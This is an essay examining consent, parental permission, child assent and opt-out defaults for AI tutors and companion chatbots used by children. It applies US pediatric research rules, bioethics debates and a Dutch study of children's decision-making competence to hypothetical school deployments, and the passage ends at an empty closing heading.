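# Consent, assent and opt-out defaults when AI systems are deployed to children

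## Who can agree on a child's behalf, and what a default does

Children encounter AI systems at school, through accounts that a school or district manages, and at home, through chatbots and other consumer products. In both settings, someone's agreement or silence decides whether a child uses the system. Consent rules determine whose agreement is needed. Most of their vocabulary comes from medicine and data protection law, which are built around asking one person about one thing, and schools rarely work that way.

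Suppose Nora, a twelve-year-old, logs in to her school account to do her math homework and finds an AI tutor that answers questions, sets problems and remembers her mistakes. Many people may have agreed to something before she types a word. The company that sells the tutor chose to offer it to children her age, and probably accepted the terms of the company that supplies its language model. Her state's education department may have put the tutor on an approved list. The district signed a contract, and an administrator switched the tutor on for the whole seventh grade. Her teacher assigned it. Her father may have signed a general technology form in August, or received an email he never opened. Nora clicked a button to get past the welcome screen. Alternatively, the tutor may have arrived in an update to software the district bought years ago, without anyone deciding anything about Nora's grade.

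### The terms

Consent, in the strict sense, is a competent person's informed, voluntary and revocable agreement on their own behalf. By that definition, nobody has consented to Nora's use of the tutor. The law does not treat her as competent, and her father would be agreeing for someone else. He can give parental permission, which many laws call "parental consent". That name makes it easy to miss that a father can give valid permission for something his daughter hates.

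Assent is a child's own affirmative agreement, which an adult asks for even though the child cannot legally consent. Birchley (2022), in *Anything Goes?*, traces the word's use in bioethics to a 1977 report by a US national commission on research ethics. American rules for medical research now generally ask for both a parent's permission and the child's assent. Dissent is a child's refusal or objection, which a rule may or may not treat as binding. Birchley finds that writers on research often treat a child's dissent as a veto, while writers on treatment sometimes call it decisive but still let a doctor override it to prevent harm. People also ask for assent for different reasons. One small study suggested that clinicians wanted it partly to get the child to cooperate and to avoid lawsuits. Nora's click on the welcome screen was not assent, because nobody offered her the option of saying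 no.

The district's agreement is an example of school authorization, in which a company relies on a school's agreement, instead of each parent's, to collect pupils' data.

A default is what happens to a child when the person asked does nothing. An opt-in rule leaves the child out until someone says yes, and an opt-out rule includes the child until someone says no. Researchers who study schools call these active and passive consent, though the term "passive consent" assumes without argument that doing nothing is a form of consent.

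### What makes an agreement valid

In medicine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, valid consent requires that a person has the capacity to decide, has the relevant information, and agrees voluntarily. The person must also be able to change their mind. All of these conditions are harder to meet in a school.

Informed consent takes more than handing over information, because people who join medical trials often misunderstand plain-language forms and overestimate what the trial will do for them, and very long forms make this worse. One legal standard requires disclosing whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant. Applied to Nora's father, that means he doesn't need an explanation of neural networks, but he should be told whether the tutor keeps her conversations, who reads them, how often it gets the mathematics wrong and what happens if she confides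 in it.

Competence raises an issue specific to children, because the person who signs is not the person the tutor affects. Competence also comes in degrees, and how much a valid decision requires may depend on the decision. A twelve-year-old could be competent to choose between two maths programs but not to permit the indefinite use of her conversations.

Schools have the most difficulty with the requirement that consent be voluntary. *Consent in Schools*, which the campaign group Privacy International published in December 2026, gives three reasons: most countries compel some schooling, most families cannot easily move to another school, and a state school is a public authority with power over the people it is asking. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) likewise treats consent as unlikely to be free where such an imbalance of power exists. A patient whose doctor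 invites her to join the doctor's own study is in much the same position. She may fear worse care if she declines, even though nobody has threatened her, and bioethicists often regard her agreement as involuntary.

But nobody thinks a patient's consent to an unpleasant drug is void just because it is the only treatment for her fatal illness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent discusses one explanation, that an offer invalidates consent only when the offer itself unfairly narrows the person's options. On that view, a district invalidates a parent's agreement if it makes the tutor the only way to hand in homework, but may not if it also accepts a paper worksheet of equal standing. Privacy International's objection is then strongest against requests that come with no real alternative.

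Not every tool needs a full consent process, just as patients don't usually sign a form for a routine blood draw. Robust consent matters more as an intervention becomes riskier, more private and more controversial, and as the people carrying it out have more conflicts of interest and less supervision. A school district can reasonably use different procedures for a spelling checker and a chatbot that talks to children about their feelings, even if it buys both in the same package.

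### Four questions for any rule

A consent regime is a rule that answers four questions:

1. Who decides? It may be the company, the state, the district, the parent, the child, or several of them with separate vetoes.
2. What does silence mean? This is the default.
3. What does the decision cover? It may be a single tool, a use of data such as training a model on pupils' conversations, or a whole class of systems, for instance all student-facing AI (AI that pupils use themselves, as opposed to tools that only staff use).
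4. What does a refusing child get instead?

Public debate tends to focus on who decides, but the other three can matter as much. A rule that lets parents decide can still leave them with very little control.

Hospitals that test all incoming patients for HIV unless they object, and countries that take organs from the dead unless they registered a refusal, often defend the practice as "presumed consent". The phrase might mean that the person agreed by staying quiet. That works when a convention makes silence a signal, as when a patient sees the needle and holds out an arm, but not when a parent never opened the email. Under the GDPR, consent requires a "clear affirmative act". The phrase might instead mean that the person would have said yes if asked, which is a factual claim about parents that somebody would have to check. A defender who can show neither could still argue, without claiming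 consent, that the benefit is large enough and the harm small enough to go ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests this is the main appeal of opt-out organ donation, where the recipient gains far more than the dead donor loses.

That last argument is the most honest one available for many school opt-outs. It requires the district to show that the tutor works and does little harm, which it cannot do by counting the parents who didn't object. It also requires that opting out be easy, because a refusal form on the ninth page of a handbook does not respect anyone's choice.

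Opt-in excludes children whose parents never read the form as well as those whose parents object, and switching the default alone can change participation substantially (the default effect). The political theorist Amy Gutmann (1993), in *Democracy & democratic education*, holds that no educable child may be excluded from an education adequate for democratic citizenship, whatever the "parental interest (or disinterest)". If an AI tutor were part of such an education, an opt-in rule would make a child's schooling depend on whether a parent reads the form. This objection to opt-in is much weaker if the tutor is one of several decent ways to teach fractions.

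Deciding how much a single consent should cover involves a trade-off. Bioethicists usually dislike carte blanche consent, in which a patient accepts whatever the doctor thinks best, and prefer agreement to something specific. The GDPR similarly calls for separate consent for each purpose. A form signed in August that accepts "educational technology" for the school year is close to carte blanche. But a district that asks about every tool separately will send home dozens of forms, and busy parents will stop reading them. US research rules have allowed broad consent in one area since 2018, letting a person who donates blood in a trial authorize future research on it without being asked each time.

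The right to refuse is only as good as the alternative offered to the child. If Nora's father says no to the AI tutor and she spends the lesson in the library with nothing to do, other parents will notice and say yes. Some changes also leave individuals no way to opt out. If the teacher plans every lesson around the tutor, Nora attends those lessons whether or not she has a login. Public health has long faced this problem. A new traffic rule, for example, doesn't need each driver's consent. Elected or accountable bodies make such decisions, and parents get a vote or a public meeting instead of a personal veto.

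### Why anyone's agreement should count

There are four main grounds for giving one of these people a say, and they pull against each other.

The child's welfare is the least controversial consideration. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has not ratified, requires official decisions to treat the child's best interests as "a primary consideration". But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* points out, people disagree deeply about what is best for a child, and often nobody can predict how each option would turn out. Welfare by itself also doesn't settle who should decide. Nora's father knows her better than the district does, but the district's security staff are far better placed to judge whether the company will leak her data, a risk few parents could assess from a form.

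The child's developing autonomy is a separate concern with two parts, the first of which is about the adult she will become. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children hold certain rights "in trust", which adults must not use up before the child can exercise them. He called these, taken together, a right to an open future. Critics have questioned how open that future must be, since keeping every option alive is impossible. Serious musical training, for example, closes off other careers. Millum, in *No right to an open future*, goes further and argues that whatever is sound in such claims already follows from the child's interests or from other uncontroversial rights. The idea could be used to argue for or against an AI tutor, because skill in mathematics gives the child more options later, while a habit of relying on the tutor, or a permanent record of her mistakes at twelve, might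 close some off.

The other part concerns the child as she is now. Under the same UN convention, a child who can form views has a right to express them, and adults must give them weight according to her age and maturity. She has a right to influence the decision, but an adult still makes it. English law went further for some children in the Gillick case of the 1980s. A mother wanted to stop doctors from giving contraception to girls under sixteen without their parents' consent. She lost, and Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide gives way once the child understands enough to decide for herself.

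In later cases, English courts let a competent fifteen-year-old accept treatment but held that they could override her refusal for her own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on children's rights finds this hard to defend, because she must understand the same facts to accept an operation as to refuse it. A school that welcomed Nora's assent but ignored her dissent would have the same problem.

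The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* describes two ways philosophers justify parental authority. On the trust view, associated with Jeffrey Blustein and David Archard, parents may make decisions for a child, and exclude others from making them, only because they have a duty to care for the child. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift give more weight to parents' own interest in an intimate, trusting relationship with a child, but they conclude in *Family Values* that families do not need the extensive rights parents now have. The two views differ on what counts as a good reason to refuse. A father who refuses the tutor because it confuses Nora is acting as her trustee. If he refuses because he does not want a machine discussing right and wrong with his daughter, he is also claiming something for himself, and that claim is much stronger against a chatbot that gives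 life advice than against one that drills long division.

Parents and children can want different things. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, treats the case as that of a fifteen-year-old who had no right to decide on her own education.

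The last ground is the public's interest in schooling. A democracy needs citizens who can reason and who respect one another's rights, and Gutmann concludes that parents, professionals and the public must share authority over education. In a later essay, *Educating for Individual Freedom and Democratic Citizenship*, Gutmann (2021) warns against groups that claim absolute authority over their "own" children's education and so treat the children as a means of passing on a culture. Vaccination is the standard case in which the public interest conflicts with parental authority. American states commonly require vaccines for children, but many let parents claim nonmedical exemptions, and Feldman (2021) argues in *Vaccination and the Child's Right to an Open Future* that these exemptions may violate the rights of the child. The case for compelling a child to use an AI tutor is much weaker, because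 an unvaccinated child can infect her classmates, whereas Nora's refusal to use a chatbot does them very little harm. The public has an interest in her learning mathematics, but it would take a further argument to show that it has an interest in her learning it from this product.

### Agreeing to a system that changes

All of this assumes that people know what they are agreeing to. In *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), Giada Pistilli and Bruna Trevelin of the AI company Hugging Face doubt that people can know this with generative AI. The paper is mainly about people whose personal data is used to train a model, but much of its argument also applies to a child who uses one.

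Their "scope problem" is that nobody can list the outputs in advance. A voice actor who agrees to narrate audiobooks cannot foresee every sentence a model might later speak in her voice. Similarly, Nora's father cannot review what the tutor will tell her, because it composes each reply to fit what she types. This does not by itself invalidate his consent. He could not list in advance what a human tutor would say either, and medical ethics accepts consent to a new drug with side effects that no one has yet discovered, provided the researchers are not hiding anything. But he does need a fair picture of the kinds of thing that can go wrong and who is watching for them. Parents can draw on a lifetime's experience of human tutors for that, but with chatbots they depend much more on what the company and the district choose to tell them.

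The "temporality problem" is harder to answer. Consent given in September applies to the tutor as it was then. By January the company may have replaced the underlying model, added a voice and extended the memory from a week to a year, all under the same product name. Consent is also hard to withdraw fully. An administrator can switch off Nora's access in a minute, but if the company has trained a model on her conversations, removing their influence is technically difficult and may mean retraining the whole model. France's data protection authority recommended in 2024 that developers who still hold their training data retrain periodically to honor removal requests where this is not disproportionate. Pistilli and Trevelin consider that expensive and only partly effective, and they expect machine unlearning, a newer technique that tries to remove particular data from a trained model, to work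 poorly at large scale.

When a school asks for permission to use an AI tutor, that permission should cover only what the tutor is described as doing, and should lapse if the company substantially changes what it does. Training on the child's words needs a separate decision. The default should be stricter for training, which is much harder to undo than use of the tutor. A single signature for both would mean that anyone who agrees to the tutor also agrees to the training.

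Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an "autonomy trap", in which agreeing to data use today feeds systems that later sort people and narrow their choices. An adult who agrees takes this risk for herself, but Nora's father would be taking it on Nora's behalf. When she turns eighteen and can consent or withdraw for herself, there may be no way to take back her seventh-grade conversations.

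## Medical research on children: the parent permits and the child assents

Medical researchers have dealt for decades with the problem of an adult accepting a risk that a child will bear. In the United States, a federally funded study on children normally needs approval from an ethics board, permission from a parent and, if the child is old enough, the child's own agreement. Researchers approach the family only after the board has judged the risks acceptable.

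### Where the rules came from

In 1974 Congress created a national commission on research ethics, after journalists exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Research on children had its own scandals. Starting in the 1950s, researchers at the Willowbrook State School in New York, an institution for children with intellectual disabilities, deliberately infected some of the children with hepatitis. Their parents had signed consent forms, but after overcrowding closed the ordinary wards to newcomers in 1964, some parents could get a child admitted only by agreeing to the study, because the research unit still had places.

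The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects sent its recommendations on children, *Research Involving Children* (1977), to the President in September of that year. Ten months later, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published draft rules based on them, *Proposed Regulations on Research Involving Children* (1978). Its successor, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), issued the final version in 1983 and still applies it, with minor amendments, as Subpart D of 45 CFR Part 46, the federal regulations on human research. Subpart D applies only to research that HHS conducts or supports. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of the products it regulates, but a software company that tests a homework app on children with its own money usually falls under neither set of rules.

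### The risk categories

The ethics board, called an institutional review board in American law, must place each study in one of four categories. The categories depend on whether the study's risk is minimal, meaning no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine physical and psychological examinations.

Section 404 covers studies that involve no more than minimal risk, such as a questionnaire about sleep. The board has to find that the researchers have made adequate arrangements to ask the children for their assent and the parents for their permission. It may accept one parent's permission.

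Section 405 covers studies that carry more risk but might directly benefit the child who takes part, such as a trial of a new cancer drug. The board must find that the expected benefit justifies the risk, and that the balance of benefit and risk is at least as good for the child as that of the available alternatives. One parent's permission can again be enough.

Section 406 covers studies that carry more than minimal risk and offer the child no direct benefit, such as one that adds a spinal tap for a child with leukemia. The board can approve only a minor increase over minimal risk. The procedure must resemble what such children already go through, and the study must be likely to produce vitally important knowledge about their disorder or condition. Both parents must agree, unless one is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or only one has legal responsibility for the child.

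Section 407 covers a study that fits none of these categories but might help with a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare. The Secretary of HHS decides whether to allow it, after consulting experts and inviting public comment. Both parents must agree here too, with the same exceptions.

These categories limit what parents can permit. A mother who believes in medical science still cannot enroll her healthy son in a risky experiment that would help only other people, unless the Secretary has approved it.

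People disagree about whose daily life sets the baseline. The commission had referred to healthy children, but the federal definition leaves those words out. Read literally, it might let a board approve more dangerous research on children whose daily lives are already dangerous. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) recommended using the experience of average, healthy children as the standard.

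### Who in the family must agree

Under Section 408, the board first decides whether the children are capable of assent, considering their ages, maturity and psychological state. It can decide this once for the whole study or separately for each child. The rules set no age for assent. The commission had suggested seven, and the Institute of Medicine's committee reported that most boards it knew of expected researchers to seek assent from children over six or seven.

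If the children are capable, researchers must normally ask them. A board can drop this requirement in three situations:

- The children's capacity is so limited that nobody can reasonably consult them.
- The study might give the child an important direct benefit that is available only through research.
- The board could waive an adult's consent to the same study. Among other conditions, the study must involve no more than minimal risk and be impracticable without the waiver.

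The direct-benefit exception is the one that lets adults override a child who understands and says no. Suppose standard drugs have failed a ten-year-old with cancer, and a trial offers the only plausible treatment left. His parents can enroll him even if he refuses. If he could get the same drug from his own doctor, the exception would not apply, and his refusal would keep him out of the trial.

Subpart D has no separate rule about dissent, so a child's refusal matters only because it means the required assent is missing. If a review board decides that four-year-olds are too young to assent, nothing in Subpart D requires a researcher to stop when a four-year-old screams and pulls his arm away.

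Parents must receive the information that an adult volunteer would get, including the purpose of the research, how long it will last, its foreseeable risks, the alternatives, and the right to leave without penalty. A board can waive parental permission on the same grounds as an adult's consent. It can also waive permission where asking parents would not be a reasonable way to protect the child. The regulation's example is neglected and abused children, and the commission had also mentioned conditions for which state law lets teenagers seek treatment on their own. In such cases the board must substitute another protection. The Institute of Medicine suggests an independent advocate who checks that the teenager understands the study and is joining freely.

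Children in state care also get an advocate if the study falls under section 406 or 407. The advocate must have no other connection to the research or to the organization acting as the child's guardian.

### Silence is not assent

Subpart D's definition of assent excludes silence: "Mere failure to object should not, absent affirmative agreement, be construed as assent." A researcher who tells a class about a study and enrolls everyone who stays quiet has therefore not obtained their assent. A school that gives every pupil an AI tutor unless someone complains is also treating silence as agreement.

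The sentence applies to children, and opt-out letters usually go to parents. But permission also means agreement, so researchers who want to enroll every child whose parents don't reply generally need the review board to waive parental permission. The letter is then an extra safeguard.

To waive parental permission, a review board has to find that the risk is minimal and that the study could not practicably go ahead without the waiver. A district that describes parents' silence as consent can skip both findings.

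### How much a refusal should count

The screaming four-year-old would have a better chance of being heeded under the main international guidelines on health research. They distinguish a "deliberate objection", which even a child too young to assent can make, from the crying of a baby who would cry at almost anything. Researchers must respect a deliberate objection even when the parents have given permission. The only exception is when the child needs treatment that is unavailable outside the research, the study treatment has a clear prospect of benefit, and both the child's doctor and the parent think it is the best option available. This exception depends on people who know the child, whereas in the United States the review board can settle the matter in advance for everyone in the study.

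The international guidelines also require researchers to overrule parents who push a child to continue for reasons of their own, if continuing isn't in the child's best clinical interest. Like the American rules, the guidelines set no age for assent and tie it to the child's maturity and circumstances. They treat the agreement of adolescents near adulthood as ethically, though not legally, equivalent to consent, and require researchers to ask again when a participant comes of age.

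The American Academy of Pediatrics is mostly concerned with ordinary treatment, where refusing can harm the child's health. *Informed Consent in Decision-Making in Pediatric Practice* (2016), the technical report that accompanied its policy, describes a gradual process in which the child's opinion carries more weight as she matures. Under the Academy's policy, a young patient's refusal should carry considerable weight when the treatment is not essential or can safely wait, which leaves the doctor to judge what is essential.

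Some pediatric ethicists consider this too weak. William Bartholome, a pediatrician, objected to an earlier Academy statement, and Crist reports that Jason Wasserman and his co-authors have taken up his position. Bartholome argued that doctors should always ask the child for permission and apologize when they act against the child's wishes. An apology would not change the treatment, but it would stop doctors from pretending that the child had agreed.

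Wasserman has also defended a larger role for parents. In *Reasons to Amplify the Role of Parental Permission in Pediatric Treatment*, Navin and Wasserman argue that the Academy understates the value of informed parents, partly because parents can resist poor medical habits that doctors follow by default. The two positions are compatible, because giving a parent or a child more say does not require taking it from the other, and each can catch something that the professionals have missed.

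### What assent is for

How much weight a child's refusal deserves depends on why the child is asked. *Pediatric Assent in Clinical Practice* (2024), a review of 29 articles on treatment published between 2010 and 2020, found wide agreement that assent is morally valuable but much less on what it means or why it is valuable. Some of the reasons concerned respect for the child and others concerned useful results, and writers often did not make clear which they meant. The review also found that writers used the word for two long processes, one in which doctors learn what a child wants during an illness and another in which the child becomes able to make such decisions.

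If the purpose of assent is to respect the child's autonomy, her answer should change what happens, at least in most cases. But she also has to understand the choice, so the age at which children become competent, which a Dutch study tried to measure, is very important. On this view, asking a five-year-old to agree to a randomized trial accomplishes little.

If assent is meant to teach autonomy, it makes sense to let children practice early on small decisions. But adults may ask a question when they have already settled the answer. A child who says no and gets the injection anyway learns that her answer didn't matter. Doctors can avoid this by offering choices they are willing to honor, such as which arm to use, and by telling her that the injection itself is not up to her.

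If the purpose of assent is to prevent distress, the child's understanding hardly matters. A toddler who is terrified of a scanner suffers whether or not he knows what it is for. This is the best argument for giving dissent more weight than assent. A young child may agree only to please the adult, so her agreement is poor evidence that the study is good for her, but her refusal is usually good evidence that she will be unhappy in it.

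A young child may refuse to take part in research only because she is tired or irritable. For that reason, the Institute of Medicine's committee thought it could be reasonable to ask her again later, if her parents agreed. Asking again once seems fair, but a researcher who keeps asking until the child gives in has worn her down.

The disagreement may be partly harmless, because the 2024 review also found that what counts as valid assent varies with the treatment, the patient's age and the culture. A hospital could reasonably seek a sixteen-year-old's assent out of respect for his autonomy and a three-year-old's to avoid frightening her, but it should know which purpose it has in each case. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Children and clinical research* (2015) starts from the idea that children have a role in determining their own lives from a young age, which is hard to reconcile with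 treating assent purely as a way to keep them calm.

### Forms and conversations

Almost everyone who writes about consent says it should be a conversation, yet institutions keep producing forms, which are easy to review and file and help in a lawsuit. The Institute of Medicine's committee found that many consent forms were too hard for the people who had to sign them. At one hospital, forms for parents required the reading level of a college graduate and had become longer but no easier to read over ten years. In another study, the forms generally required at least a twelfth-grade reading level, while the median parent at the investigators' inner-city institution read at just below a seventh-grade level.

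Children have trouble with forms too. *Beyond yes or no* (Mills, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-year British project that developed games to teach children about the law. The team worked with more than 600 children, mostly in schools, and at first asked children of every age to sign a consent form. Signatures were often missing, and when the researchers stopped to collect them, excited children signed without asking anything. One primary school pupil filled in the parent's form in red crayon. The team dropped the children's form for those under thirteen.

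In its place the researchers used an "assent mat", a set of illustrated cards. They went through the cards at the start of every session, asking whether the children were happy to be there, explaining how they would record the session and reminding everyone that they could stop. One child said he was happy to stay, then remembered a letter he was writing to a pen pal, went back to class to finish it and rejoined the next week. Others who didn't want to appear on camera performed their play with puppets from behind a screen. Some children never said no aloud but walked off or only watched, and the researchers learned to treat this as possible dissent.

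The cards did not override a teacher's authority. In one secondary school, many pupils said they did not want to be there because they were missing PE or art. Their teacher told them they were not allowed to leave. The researchers carried on with the session but excluded everything the group produced from their data.

At one school's request, the team also ran part of the project on an opt-out basis in three schools. Parents had a week to object, and nobody did. Mills and colleagues suggest that this may have been because the schools strongly endorsed the research. Elsewhere the team used opt-in forms and, for one school, translated them into five languages. Few parents returned the forms, but some who did clearly refused. These were different schools, so the contrast doesn't prove that some parents in the opt-out schools had unspoken objections. Even so, the absence of refusals is weak evidence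 that every family approved.

Some researchers think that only older children can give meaningful assent, which would make the cards little more than a friendly formality. Mills and colleagues answer that researchers should adapt their methods to the child, and cite a review that found children as young as two can communicate preferences without words. That finding supports listening to a two-year-old's dissent, but it doesn't show that she understands a research project. The paper describes the team's own method and has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much better the cards work than a good talk without them. A defender of forms could add that a signed page at least proves that somebody asked, but that is a low standard if the child signed to get to the game.

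### A reading tutor under the research rules

Suppose researchers with an HHS grant want to test a reading tutor in the class of Nora's seven-year-old brother, Sam. He would read aloud to a tablet, and an AI system would point out the words he got wrong.

Researchers who study children in schools might not need anyone's permission under the federal rules. HHS exempts research, including research on children, that takes place in ordinary educational settings and studies normal educational practices unlikely to harm pupils' chances of learning the required material. A comparison of two ways of teaching phonics would usually qualify. Whether software that records seven-year-olds counts as a normal educational practice is debatable. The more schools buy such software, the easier it becomes to call it normal, so a product could avoid review if schools adopt it widely before anyone has studied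 it.

If the board did not accept the exemption, it would probably put the tutor under section 404. The software may mark a correct word wrong and embarrass Sam, but human teachers do that too. A careful board would ask whether the software makes more mistakes with some accents than others, because a low average error rate could hide the fact that the tutor constantly corrects a few children for how they speak. If the answer was reassuring, one parent's permission and Sam's assent would normally be enough.

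Suppose the company also wants to keep the recordings to train its next model. If the board considers a permanent archive of children's voices more than minimal risk, that part of the study must fit another category. Section 405 doesn't apply because training a future model wouldn't benefit Sam. Section 406 requires that the research yield knowledge about the children's disorder or condition, and Sam has no such condition. Section 407 requires that the research address a serious problem affecting children and that the Secretary approve it. So the researchers could test the tutor but would have to delete the recordings or protect them well enough to reduce the risk to minimal.

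Sam's refusal would also count for more than in an ordinary lesson. The direct-benefit exception applies only when the benefit is available nowhere else, and he can practice reading with his teacher. If he said he didn't like talking to the tablet, he would read a book with an adult instead.

### A companion chatbot under the research rules

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to for friendship or emotional support. Suppose the same researchers want to give one to healthy fourteen-year-olds for six months.

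The board would have to decide whether the risk is minimal. The chatbot might give bad advice to a teenager in crisis, collect secrets she would tell nobody else, or take up time she would have spent with friends. A researcher could reply that many teenagers already talk to chatbots, so the study adds nothing to the risks of daily life. This reply revives the old dispute about the baseline. If the standard is whatever children already do, a product becomes minimal risk by becoming popular. Using average, healthy children as the baseline does not fully solve this, because they may be using the product too. The board would need to ask both which risks children currently face and which risks adults are right to accept for them.

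If the board finds more than minimal risk, the researchers could try section 405 and argue that the chatbot benefits its users. This argument would be plausible in a study of lonely teenagers with good preliminary evidence that the chatbot helps. The board would still have to compare the chatbot with alternatives such as a school counselor or a club. For healthy teenagers who just enjoy the conversation, the researchers would have to persuade the board that enjoyment is a direct benefit large enough to justify the risk.

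Section 406 does not cover healthy teenagers, since they have no disorder or condition to study. The remaining route is review by the Secretary and a panel of experts. A government-funded study could therefore need a cabinet secretary's decision before giving teenagers a product that a company might release to millions of them without asking any board.

The comparison is a little unfair, because many ordinary childhood activities would fail the same test. Researchers could not easily justify assigning healthy children to play tackle football, but parents routinely sign them up for it. Research rules are strict because participants bear risks partly for other people's benefit, whereas a teenager who downloads an app does so for herself. The categories are still a good source of questions. A company that sells an AI companion to fourteen-year-olds should be able to say what benefit it expects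 and how that compares with the alternatives.

Parental permission is a harder question here than for the reading tutor. A teenager may want to ask a chatbot about her sexuality or about violence at home, and telling her parents could put her in danger. The research rules allow researchers to go without parental permission in such cases, but only if someone else protects her. A chatbot that only keeps her conversations private from her parents gives her no independent advocate.

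Patients in trials often believe that the research is meant to treat them, when its purpose is to produce knowledge. Ethicists call this the therapeutic misconception, and families might make a similar mistake with a companion chatbot. A teenager could take the chatbot's warm replies as evidence that the company behind it is looking after her, when the company may mainly want her to keep using it. The Institute of Medicine's committee discusses a proposal that consent forms for early trials should state that participants can expect no benefit, unless the researchers can make a good case for one. A company with no evidence that its companion helps teenagers could likewise tell families to expect no benefit.

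### Where the analogy fails

Schools that adopt the terms "permission" and "assent" from medicine usually don't adopt the ethics board. In research, this independent board rules out unacceptable studies before parents are asked for permission. A parent who gets a form about an AI tutor often has to judge the tool herself, without the board's expertise or access to the company's evidence, and she may assume that somebody has already reviewed it. Hospitals would not ask each family to evaluate a trial's toxicology data, and adding more detail to a school's form doesn't solve this problem.

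Schools also lack a study protocol, the document that fixes what researchers will do to each participant. Researchers normally need the board's approval to change the procedure, and they tell participants about important new findings. A company can change its tutor without such approval, and often nobody collects the results that could produce new findings. Parents who gave permission in September may hear nothing more, even if the tutor turns out to teach badly.

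The law also compels children to attend school. Unlike research participants, who can leave without penalty, pupils can't walk out of a mathematics lesson, and few people think they should be able to. Mills and colleagues found that some teachers worried that children who learned to withdraw from research would start withdrawing from lessons. That worry is reasonable if dissent covers everything that happens at school. A narrower rule would let teachers require Sam to practice reading, but not with software that records him. His refusal would be binding for the recording, for any chatbot that asks about his feelings, and for the use of his words to train a model, because he can learn to read without any of them.

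Research studies end, and researchers must tell participants how long a study is likely to last. Under the international guidelines, they must also ask a child again when she becomes an adult. A single permission form can cover a school account from kindergarten to graduation, and a companion app has no natural end. Schools could fix their part of this problem fairly easily by having every permission expire at the end of the school year.

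## The Dutch study of when children can decide for themselves

American review boards judge for themselves whether the children in a study are old enough to assent, and national laws set the age for asking a child's consent to research anywhere from 12 to 18. Lawmakers chose these ages with little evidence about children's ability to decide. Between 2012 and 2014, Irma Hein of the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam and her colleagues gathered such evidence by interviewing children who were deciding whether to join a real medical study.

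In *Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research*, Hein, Troost and colleagues (2015) report that 161 of 209 eligible patients took part. They were between 6 and 18 years old, with an average age of 10.6. Their doctors had offered them a place in one of ten randomized trials or three observational studies, in departments ranging from cancer care to eye care. Most earlier researchers had measured only one part of competence, sometimes with invented decisions, according to Hein, Troost and colleagues (2015), in *Why is it hard to make progress in assessing children's decision-making competence?*

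### The interview

The Dutch researchers adapted the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR), an interview for adults that Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso published in 2001. Researchers have used it mostly with people whose ability to consent is in doubt, such as patients with dementia or schizophrenia. The interviewer explains a study in parts, asks questions along the way and scores the answers, all in about 15 to 20 minutes.

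The questions cover four abilities: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. In a trial that gives half of the children a placebo, a girl shows understanding if she can explain that some children will get a pill with no medicine in it, and appreciation if she realizes that she could be one of them. She shows reasoning if she can compare joining with not joining, including what each would mean for her daily life. She expresses a choice if she gives a clear answer.

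For the children's version, the researchers simplified the language and used picture cards to explain unfamiliar procedures. They also asked the children what their parents and friends would think of the decision.

No independent test of competence exists, so the researchers had to check the interview against human judgment. *Assessing children's competence to consent in research by a standardized tool* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2012) describes the method. The doctor recruiting for the trial would hold the usual conversation with the family and record whether the child seemed competent. Two experts from child psychiatry, psychology or medical ethics would then watch a video of the conversation and give their verdicts, and the three would settle any disagreement by discussion. Within 48 hours, someone else would conduct the MacCAT-CR interview.

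This is a reasonable way to start, but it can't make the interview more accurate than the people whose judgments it is meant to match. In one study that Hein and colleagues cite, experienced psychiatrists who assessed the same elderly patients reached only fair to moderate agreement. Doctors also tend to call a child competent when they approve of the child's decision.

### The age limits

The experts who scored the interviews classified 100 of the children as competent and 61 as not. The competent children were 12.4 years old on average and the others 8.9. Children aged 11.2 and above were generally competent, those aged 9.6 and below generally were not, and those in between were in transition. Tanaka, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *Medical staff's sense of awareness of informed consent for adolescent cancer patients*, give 10.4 as the best single cutoff age.

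The upper age limit of 11.2 years has a specificity of 90%, which means that nine out of ten children judged incompetent were younger than that, not that nine out of ten eleven-year-olds are competent. About one in ten of the competent children was younger than 9.6, so ignoring everyone under ten would miss some children who could decide.

Age explained about 56% of the variation in competence and IQ another 13%. Sex, ethnicity, family background and experience of illness added very little beyond age and IQ. Parents were more lenient than the experts and thought that 33 of the 61 children classified as incompetent could make the decision, which is a reason not to rely on a parent's word that a child "understands all this".

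The researchers also found no sign that riskier decisions required more of a child. But only 16 of the 161 children faced a decision in the highest risk group, so they could easily have missed such an effect.

### The proposal to ask for consent at twelve

In *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* (2015), Hein, De Vries and colleagues recommend that both child and parent consent to research from the child's twelfth birthday until adulthood. Each would get their own information sheet and sign their own form. Dutch law already requires this dual consent. The change would be larger in the United States, where a twelve-year-old gives only assent, which a review board can sometimes waive. The researchers suggest individual interviews for children between 10 and 12, and for older children whose competence is in doubt. They think interviewing every child would burden families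 and hospitals too much.

Hein and colleagues keep parents involved because a child who reasons well about a trial may still be impulsive or overlook the long term. They think parents provide the calm setting in which the child can use her abilities.

Some ethicists object that the interview rewards explicit reasoning and gives too little weight to emotions and values. A child might reason well from values she will drop in two years. Hein and colleagues reply that the experts would probably have noticed immature values, but concede that if they did not, the study counted too many children as competent. Any fixed age will also misclassify some children on both sides of it. If both the child and the parents must consent, they may disagree. Dutch evaluations found this was not a concern in practice, and in exceptional cases Dutch law lets a competent child's decision prevail to prevent serious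 harm.

Another weakness is that the age limits come from a single sample, and the researchers wanted to test them on new data. They describe children older than 11.2 years as comparable to adults, although their sample included no adults.

### When doctors and the interview disagree

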